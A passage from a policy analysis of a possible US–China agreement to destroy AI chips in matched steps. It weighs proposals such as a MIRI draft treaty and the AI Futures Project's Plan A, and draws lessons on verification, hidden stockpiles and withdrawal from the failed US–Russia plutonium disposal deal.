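People who discussed the idea online disagreed about how accurate that count would be. One expected intelligence agencies on both sides to get within 5%, since nobody would have much reason to falsify ordinary business records until late in the race. Another pointed out that Bloomberg and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had published estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production that differed by 50%, and doubted that spies would soon do better. Each country might also reasonably distrust production records from the other's chip makers.

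Another participant objected to comparing chips with nuclear warheads. Surplus warheads add nothing to the economy unless their uranium becomes reactor fuel, whereas even old AI chips can do useful civilian work. Destroying chips would therefore deprive each country of computing power useful to its economy, a loss that destroying missiles did not involve.

### A draft treaty that keeps most of the chips

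*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and some kinds of AI research. Most chips would stay in use, in declared facilities where inspectors could monitor what was running on them.

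The reason for considering destruction was breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a restricted capability after leaving or breaking an agreement. A country with working data centres might need very little time. If countries got rid of their existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries much longer to intervene.

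Scher and colleagues still preferred monitored use, mainly because it would preserve the benefits of existing AI models and so be easier for governments to accept. They were optimistic that strong inspection, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would stop a country that tried to break out. They also admitted they might have struck the wrong balance.

Their preference depends heavily on inspections working. Current chips have few built-in security features, so the researchers thought gathering them in declared facilities was the only feasible alternative to destroying them all. Better features might take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, if inspectors could not verify how some chips were used, the owner would have to switch them off. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly chip production to stop a country from building up factories and then withdrawing.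 The researchers suggested banning production of new chips altogether if tracking them proved impossible.

### Plan A and the threat of destruction

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030.

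According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Companies could keep training and selling AI there, up to a limit that both governments would raise together.

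Plan A restrains improvements in AI software but lets the number of chips keep growing. If the deal failed, the two countries would resume the race with much more compute than they had when they stopped. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down, so that both countries return to roughly where they were before it.

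The scenario's way of guaranteeing this is mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each country can disable or destroy the other's AI chips if the other breaks the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it would work:

1. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them. China puts its own in Canada, where the United States can do the same.
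2. American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese chips need the same messages from the United States.
3. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres. The United States has the same power over China's.
4. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", beyond the other's reach, in amounts that match the two countries' positions before the deal.

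Putting the data centres in third countries is meant to let a government destroy them without killing anyone or attacking its rival's territory. The threat of destruction also has to cover chip factories and the robots that could build more factories, because a country that kept these could soon replace its data centres. Plan A confines both to special economic zones that the rival can destroy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a looser arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it. That threat relies on the means of sabotage each state already has, whereas under Plan A the two governments would deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

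Plan A therefore uses destruction as a penalty, which neither country carries out if the deal works. Under Greenblatt's proposal, both countries would destroy chips at the agreed time, even if neither had done anything wrong.

The scenario's authors think governments will probably not adopt it. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors gave it a 3 to 15% chance, while a summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. The authors estimated a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman argues that a scenario cannot test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. The authors present it as a recommendation, but with a 48% chance of breakdown, what happens afterward matters almost as much as how the deal would run.

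### How inspectors could check the destruction

Scher and colleagues left the method of destroying chips to a later annex, but their draft covers most of the other steps involved. They wrote it for worn-out and surplus chips, and the same steps could be used in an agreement to destroy working ones.

Within 120 days each country would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and each country would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then compare it with what they found on site.

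A country would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Records of who held the chips at each stage would make it harder to swap them in transit.

Inspectors would watch the chips being destroyed, and the coalition's technical body would receive a certificate for each batch. Shredding is an obvious method. Even broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so a country could not write off good chips as defective and keep using them. The draft also bans salvaging parts without permission.

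Serial numbers alone would prove little, because a country could put a genuine number on a broken or counterfeit chip. Inspectors would probably have to run a sample of the chips before shredding them.

However, inspectors can only watch the destruction of chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of AI agreements into controlling the use of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding existing hidden chips. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less compute, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors would have more buildings to check. Destroying a chip removes the need to monitor its use but doesn't help inspectors find hidden chips.

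New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so this advantage may shrink. While it lasts, inspectors would mainly have to search for chips that a country already owned when it joined the agreement.

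Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues thought a site with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, were unsure about one with 1,000, and expected one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Sales records can help find smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips does not necessarily reveal where they are, and Epoch AI identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. But it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments with inspectors,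 informants and access to company records should do much better.

The AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In its supplement on covert projects, it estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to Forethought, China has about 8% of the world's compute before the deal in the scenario, so hiding 1.4% would mean hiding roughly a sixth of China's stock.

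### What hidden chips would do to a deal

The effect of hidden chips depends on how deep the agreed cut is. Suppose a country hides a share *u* of its true stock, declares the rest, and destroys a share *f* of what it declared. It keeps the undestroyed part of the declared stock and everything it hid, so the share left is:

(1 − *f*)(1 − *u*) + *u*

If a party to the agreement hides 5% of its chips and destroys 90% of the 95% it declares, it keeps 9.5% in declared chips plus the hidden 5%, or 14.5% of its original stock. That is 45% more than the 10% the agreement allows.

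| Share of the stock hidden | Left after destroying 50% of declared chips | Left after destroying 90% | Left after destroying 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 50.8% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 15% | 57.5% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

An agreement to destroy half the chips could work even if countries' chip counts were fairly inaccurate. If the agreement required destroying 99%, a country that hid even the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project thinks might escape detection would have two and a half times its allowance. Countries could therefore begin with a modest cut and make deeper ones as their counts improved.

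The country with fewer chips has more to fear from a hidden stock. In the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute before the deal, ten times China's share. If both countries agreed to destroy 90% of their chips and the United States hid 5% of its original stock, the hidden chips would amount to 4% of the original world total. That would be five times the 0.8% China would have left if it complied fully.

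### How much time destruction would buy

The number of AI chips is growing, so a cut returns a country to the stock it had at some earlier date. If the stock doubles every *T* months, destroying a share *f* sets it back by:

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) months

Destroying half the chips undoes one doubling of compute, and destroying 90% undoes about 3.3. Forethought quotes growth assumptions for the 2030s from Plan A's supplements. In that scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, doubling every 5.2 months. From 2034 to 2040, it doubles about every 18 months at the middle of the assumed range.

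| Share destroyed | Setback if the stock doubles every 5.2 months | Setback if it doubles every 18 months | Time to regain the old stock if factories keep to their schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 18 months | 3 or 11 months |
| 90% | 17 months | 60 months | 5 or 17 months |
| 99% | 34 months | 120 months | 5 or 18 months |

A country that had hidden 5% of its chips would be set back 14 months instead of 17 at the faster rate, and 50 instead of 60 at the slower one.

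The last column is less encouraging. The setback is how long ago the country's stock was the size of what remains. Recovery would take that long only if chip production fell by the same share as the stock and then grew at its old rate. If the factories carried on as planned, they would make as many chips in the next doubling time as had existed before the cut. The country would therefore regain its old total after *T* × log₂(1 + *f*) months, which is at most one doubling time, however many chips it destroyed. A single round of destruction would cause only a short delay unless the agreement also limited production.

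Better software would also reduce the gains from destroying chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a country left with a tenth of its chips could train the same models again after roughly two years without building any more chips. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as hardware.

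A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going much further. The United States' allies and China would destroy a large part of their existing chips, the factories, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment for making those machines, and would disperse the teams who knew how to run this equipment. The commenter expected that a country would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again.

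Someone apparently on the scenario's team replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little under Plan A, where legal data centres are enormous, but if most of the world's chips had been destroyed, it might be only a few years from decisive power by 2040. The commenter answered that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, that spies would probably find such a project, and that it would have little to seize in a world without huge data centres or robots. Chip failure is the strongest of these points, provided the project could not get replacements. The commenter's estimate of the chance of discovery, above 70%, was a guess.

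### Objections to mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* explains how each government could destroy the other's chips but says little about how they should settle disputes before resorting to that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises this gap, using an episode from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until Xi Jinping gives way. The critique argues that an agreement should limit these contests in advance, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do, and that governments would hesitate to expose so much of their economies without such a system.

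One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately chosen little. The author invited better ideas, and argued that open research combined with the threat of destruction would still be better than no deal, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. The author made a reasonable case that a loose deal is better than none, but did not explain why a cautious government would accept one.

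The same critic thinks the signal for retaliation would be too ambiguous. Radar can detect a nuclear attack, and each side knows that the other can detect it, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree. Each government would then have to worry that the other might use its power of destruction by mistake, or for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The scenario comes closest to an answer with its monitoring system. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Good monitoring would reduce arguments about what the chips were doing, but the governments could still disagree about whether that activity was dangerous enough to break the deal.

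Equal destruction would also harm the two countries unequally. The critic imagines that China could provoke the destruction of both countries' data centres and come out ahead, because its economy might depend less on AI chips. In Forethought's scenario, however, China would fall further behind in compute. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If both lost everything except their cold storage, the American advantage would go from less than two to one back to ten to one. China might therefore lose less of its economy but much more of its standing in AI. Which loss mattered more would depend on how much each economy relied on AI by then, and neither government could know that when it signed.

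Forethought's main worry is that if the deal failed and nobody destroyed any chips, the extra compute built up by then would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Plan A is meant to prevent such an explosion, but compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks in 2033, and a day or less in 2040.

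Kokotajlo's team knew about the problem, which is why destruction is so important to the plan. Forethought doubts that it would work for three reasons:

- **Detection.** Spotting a violation might take several days, by which time the explosion could be over. The violator could also copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres.
- **Speed.** The violator could send troops to defend its data centres, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips beforehand. Forethought suggests barring each country's military from the area around its own sites.
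- **Willingness.** A government that caught its rival cheating would have to give up its own data centres as well. It might prefer to join the race.

The last of these is the most serious. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking, but if the same fear stops both sides from destroying data centres, a cheater goes unpunished. Plan A depends on each government carrying out the threat even though its own country will suffer. If factories and robots are included, that country could lose most of its physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American chip export controls, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of an economy.

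The arrangement might still hold if both governments remained convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably be fatal to them too. Forethought accepts this but points out that presidents change and public support fades. It suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments might have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy before anyone could stop it.

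A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently a member of the scenario's team, estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, but about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach: ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot follow. But governments that started this way could add chips later if they needed them. Governments that started with Plan A and then found that the threat of destruction did not work would have to persuade their countries to give up data centres and factories that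 had become enormously valuable. In a reply under the scenario's announcement, someone apparently from the team ranks a version that mainly limits compute among about five plans that can compete with the team's own.

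## Which weaknesses of the plutonium agreement would recur with chips

Under reciprocal chip destruction, the United States and China would each destroy a stated share of their AI chips. Shredding chips would not require an expensive factory like the one that caused the American half of the plutonium agreement to fail. Other weaknesses of that agreement could be worse with chips, because chips are in use, earn money for their owners and are still being produced.

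### A method one side cannot afford

The plutonium agreement committed the United States to a fuel plant it could not afford. Recycling companies already shred electronics, so neither country would have to invent or build much to destroy chips.

The weakness could return if the two governments chose to monitor chips instead of destroying them, as most published proposals favor. Friedman points out that the AI Futures Project itself considers core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring to be behind schedule or not yet begun. Its scenario nevertheless has both countries relying on such systems within about three years. A treaty that permitted only monitored use would again commit two governments to technology that nobody had run at full scale. Negotiators could guard against this by allowing either country to shred any chips it could not monitor.

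### The rival's consent to changes

The United States never got the written Russian consent it needed to bury its plutonium instead of turning it into reactor fuel. A chip agreement would rarely need a new shredding method, but its definition of an AI chip would go out of date. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so negotiators would have to revise the definition often, and each government could block a revision that hurt it.

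This might happen through the choice of unit. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Under this measure, China could keep all its H20s and use little of its allowance. If Washington later proposed a measure that gave them more weight, Beijing would have good reason to refuse.

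A refusal to agree on a new definition of the covered chips would do less damage than the lack of Russian consent did, because a country could still shred the chips covered by the old definition. Negotiators could also set a performance threshold that covered future chips automatically. They could let each country choose its own method of destruction, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### Budgets, owners and local politics

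Congress voted on the MOX plant's funding every year, and the American programme began with only $200 million, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Compensating the owners of destroyed chips could be expensive, even though shredding the chips would cost little. Governments owned the surplus plutonium, whereas companies own most AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also reports that outside investors own part of some data centres and that some companies have pledged theirs as collateral for loans. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Destroying one cluster could therefore hurt its owner, the owner's lenders and the AI company renting it.

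The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, replacing 800,000 of them would cost about $25 billion, more than three times what the United States spent on its three failed plutonium facilities. Older chips would be worth less, and newer ones provide more compute for the money, so the actual bill would probably be smaller. Congress would still have to approve the money, and the owners could sue over the amount. Friedman also notes that a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China's government can direct its companies more easily, so a chip agreement would be more likely to stall in the United States.

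On the other hand, Congress could approve the compensation in one vote before anyone shredded a chip, whereas the MOX programme needed money for decades. Local politics might be easier too. A town whose data centre lost its chips might lose some jobs and tax revenue, but nothing dangerous would be left behind, whereas South Carolina went to court over the plutonium left there.

### A schedule longer than good relations

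At the minimum rate set in 2010, the United States and Russia would have finished disposing of their plutonium in 2044, but relations collapsed within four years of the signing. Crews could shred millions of chips in months, so the leaders who signed a chip agreement might still be in office when the destruction was finished.

The gains would not last without limits on new chips, because factories could replace the old stock within one doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, a doubling time of less than eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts average growth since 2022 slightly higher, at 3.3 times a year.

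The two governments would therefore have to cooperate on production for years after the shredding ended. That cooperation would be as vulnerable to a political break as the plutonium programme was. The main difference is that both countries would already have destroyed the old chips, so a break could not reverse the destruction.

### Leverage in other quarrels

When Russia suspended the plutonium agreement, it demanded an end to American sanctions and a smaller American military presence in Eastern Europe. The most obvious dispute to link to a chip agreement is the one over export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

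In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser export controls. He reasons that a government that takes up safety work as a concession to a rival will do it half-heartedly. This is persuasive for testing AI models, which requires skill and sustained effort. It matters less for destroying chips, because inspectors can count the destroyed chips whatever the owner's motives. It would also be difficult to negotiate how many chips each country may have without discussing how many it may buy. Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible at present.

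Taiwan is another likely source of trouble for a chip agreement, since a crisis over the island would affect the chip supply that the agreement is meant to limit.

Russia could suspend the plutonium agreement as a signal partly because it lost so little by doing so. If both governments thought that uncontrolled AI threatened their survival, neither could casually suspend a chip agreement to protest against sanctions. But if one government worried less about AI than the other, it could use the other's fear as leverage, threatening to stop shredding chips unless it received concessions.

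### Leaving before much is destroyed

By the time Russia denounced the plutonium agreement, neither country had disposed of any plutonium that counted under the agreement's rules. An agreement on chips could require some destruction in the first month, so a country that left early would already have destroyed some of its chips.

A country that left the agreement could also recover quickly. Shredding chips leaves the data centre standing, with its power supply and cooling, and the owner can install new chips as soon as factories deliver them. Once replacements are no longer scarce, the destruction does not deter a country from leaving. This weakness would therefore recur if chip production continued freely, even if both countries destroyed chips on schedule.

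### Destroying chips in matched steps

Each country would also worry that it might destroy its chips and then see the other stop. Dividing the destruction into small matched steps limits this risk.

The AI Futures Project's scenario gives the United States 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China 8%. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, those shares would be 16 million and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is higher, at about 2.8 million with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but more than a third of that is in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

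The two countries agree to destroy half their chips in ten equal steps. At each step the United States shreds 800,000 H100-equivalents and China shreds 80,000. Inspectors confirm that both have finished before the next step begins. If one country goes first and the other then stops, the first has destroyed at most 5% of its original stock without the other matching it.

| What happens | United States has left | China has left | American lead |
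|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 16 million | 1.6 million | 10 to 1 |
| Both complete all ten steps | 8 million | 0.8 million | 10 to 1 |
| US goes first, China stops at step 1 | 15.2 million | 1.6 million | 9.5 to 1 |
| US goes first, China stops at step 10 | 8 million | 0.88 million | 9.1 to 1 |
| China goes first, US stops at step 10 | 8.8 million | 0.8 million | 11 to 1 |
| One large step, only the US performs | 8 million | 1.6 million | 5 to 1 |
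| One large step, only China performs | 16 million | 0.8 million | 20 to 1 |

A broken promise could halve or double the American lead if the chips were destroyed in a single large step, but would change it by about a tenth at most if they were destroyed in ten. With ten steps, the United States could go first at less risk, because it would still have more than nine times China's compute if China stopped.

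Equal steps work less well for deeper cuts, because the last ones remove a large part of what remains. If the countries were destroying 90% of their chips and China stopped at the tenth step, the American lead would fall to 5.3 to 1. A better schedule would have each country destroy the same share of its remaining chips at every step. To destroy a total share *f* in *n* steps, that share is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^(1/*n*)

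To cut its chips by 90% in ten steps, each country would destroy 20.6% of its remaining chips at each step, and one broken promise could not reduce the lead below 7.9 to 1.

New production changes the result much more than a broken promise does. Suppose the steps are monthly and the American stock would otherwise triple in a year, as the world's did in 2025. Over ten months, the United States would add 24 million H100-equivalents and shred 8 million. It would finish with 32 million, twice its starting stock.

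China would add far fewer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its total compute output is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If China adds one twenty-fifth of what the United States adds, it gains 0.96 million and finishes with 1.76 million. The American lead would grow from 10 to 1 to 18 to 1 even if both countries kept every promise, compared with about 16 to 1 without any destruction.

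These figures are rough, since Nvidia sells chips worldwide and both countries have other chip designers. But they show why China would be unlikely to accept equal percentage cuts while production continued. At these rates, the United States could replace the chips destroyed in one step in about ten days, and China in 25.

A limit on production would have to take effect from the first step. A chip typically lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI, so if both countries stopped making chips altogether, their stocks would shrink even without shredding, and shredding would speed up the decline.

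### Signing and cheating when the material is valuable

Surplus plutonium was a burden to the United States, and both countries had kept far more for weapons than their arsenals needed. Giving up 34 tonnes therefore took no usable military strength from either of them. A cut in AI chips, however, would remove computing power that companies and governments are using now.

This would make an agreement harder to sign. The owners would know what they were losing, while the benefit would be a lower risk of a disaster that many officials might doubt. The short life of chips reduces the loss somewhat. An owner might accept a small cut if it could choose which chips to shred, but it would choose the ones it was about to replace, so the cut would do very little to slow AI.

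Cheating would also be more tempting with chips. Russia had little reason to hide plutonium when it could openly keep so much, but after a deep cut in chips, every hidden chip would add to a scarce supply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) lists checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the problems that AI treaties would probably share with nuclear arms control.

Buyers already want chips enough to get them through smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk estimates about 452,000.

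Chips that Chinese companies obtained in violation of American law would complicate an agreement even if China intended to comply. To declare its full stock, China would have to list these chips, and their serial numbers could lead prosecutors to the sellers. The United States might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest count. It would also be unclear which country's cut should include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If an American company owns them, they might count towards the American cut, but destroying them would reduce the compute available to China.

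The commercial value of chips is probably a bigger obstacle to signing than a reason to cheat, because a company with a secret data centre could not openly sell its services and would lose much of the income. The military and scientific value would remain, which gives a government a reason both to refuse an agreement and to break one. However, shredding working chips would be better evidence of a government's intentions than promising to dispose of plutonium it did not need, because the government would be giving up something it could use.

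### How a country could leave

Russia left the plutonium agreement even though it gave neither country a right to leave by giving notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed nine arms-control and environmental treaties to see how a deal on AI should end. None set particular criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly dealt with what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

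A fixed term does not solve this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991 for a term of 15 years, but the Soviet Union collapsed long before the term ended.

Finke recommends an agreement to limit the compute used to train AI. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

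The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so with four months' notice members could free themselves from the limit before the outsider was ready. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

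A four-month notice period might be too long for an agreement to destroy chips. A member leaving an agreement that limited training could use its chips immediately, but one that had shredded half its chips would have to wait for new ones. If its factories had kept running at the 2025 pace, replacing the shredded chips would take more than four months, and longer if the agreement had restricted production. A destruction agreement would therefore need either a shorter notice period or good control over chip supplies to outsiders.

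The notice period would also do little to protect the two main rivals from each other. With monthly steps, a country that gave four months' notice would formally owe four more rounds of shredding, or a fifth of its original stock in the ten-step example. It would have little reason to carry them out, and its rival would probably stop as well. Keeping each step small would protect the rival better than requiring the country to keep shredding until the notice expired.

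Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing leading AI. One reason is the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, allowed no exit for about 14 years, and then required two years' notice. But Finke also reports that several members broke the treaty, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice. Together with Russia's departure from the plutonium agreement, this suggests that making an agreement hard to leave does little to make a government comply.

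### The objection from relative power

Some critics think that good inspections and small steps do not address the main difficulty. They think the United States and China are competing for power, and neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off relative to the other.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most uncompromising version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They follow the strategist Colin Gray, who held that political conflict drives arms races and that meaningful arms control between adversaries is therefore impossible. They expect China to support limits in order to slow the leader down, and to cheat on them while American courts make American companies comply. As a historical example, they cite Germany after the First World War, when other governments knew it was violating the disarmament terms of the Versailles Treaty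 but lacked the will to enforce them. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and stay ahead without an agreement.

Skeptics argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. This objection does not apply to shredding, because a chip's possible uses no longer matter once inspectors have seen it destroyed. The skeptics' concern about hidden chips and their political argument still apply.

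Friedman reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that China would cheat. The United States would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, and China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Verification cannot resolve this disagreement over terms, because it can only show whether each country is keeping its promises.

The ten-step example has this problem. Equal percentage cuts would preserve an American lead of 10 to 1, and China would give up much of its chance to close the gap. If each country destroyed 800,000 H100-equivalents at every step, China would have none left after two steps. A common ceiling of 800,000 would require China to destroy half its stock and the United States to destroy 95%. The 1987 missile treaty avoided this problem because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep none of the banned missiles, but neither the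 United States nor China is likely to give up all its AI chips.

Forethought, a sympathetic critic of Plan A, thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI taking over by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance. Forethought would still prefer a version that did more to preserve the current balance of power.

One of the scenario's writers gave a partial reply in a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, arguing that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. But this explains only why one country might want to sign at a given moment, and both have to sign. Both are most likely to want a deal when neither is sure of winning. The critic doubted that China would feel threatened enough, since it leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies.

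A stronger reply is that the race may have no winner. Scher and colleagues accept that under their agreement the United States would lose its lead and its AI industry would suffer, but they consider an uncontrolled race worse. A country gains nothing by building superintelligence first if it cannot control it. The Lowy Institute describes the opposing logic that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the benefits, so each government accepts the danger and keeps racing. That choice makes sense only if a government thinks it has a reasonable chance of surviving if it wins. The dispute therefore depends largely on how dangerous leaders believe advanced AI is.

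The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is evidence against Gray's claim that such bargains are impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave up a possible military advantage by limiting their defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States decided that it wanted those defences and withdrew. Rivals can accept limits on their relative power for a long time, but one of them may withdraw if it sees more to gain outside the agreement.

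Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite estimates that the American advantage in controlling chip supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right, the United States also has a reason to negotiate, because it could probably get better terms now than later. Friedman suggests starting with narrow obligations and concessions that governments can reverse. One small round of matched shredding comes close to this, because either country can replace the chips it destroys, even though the destruction itself is permanent.
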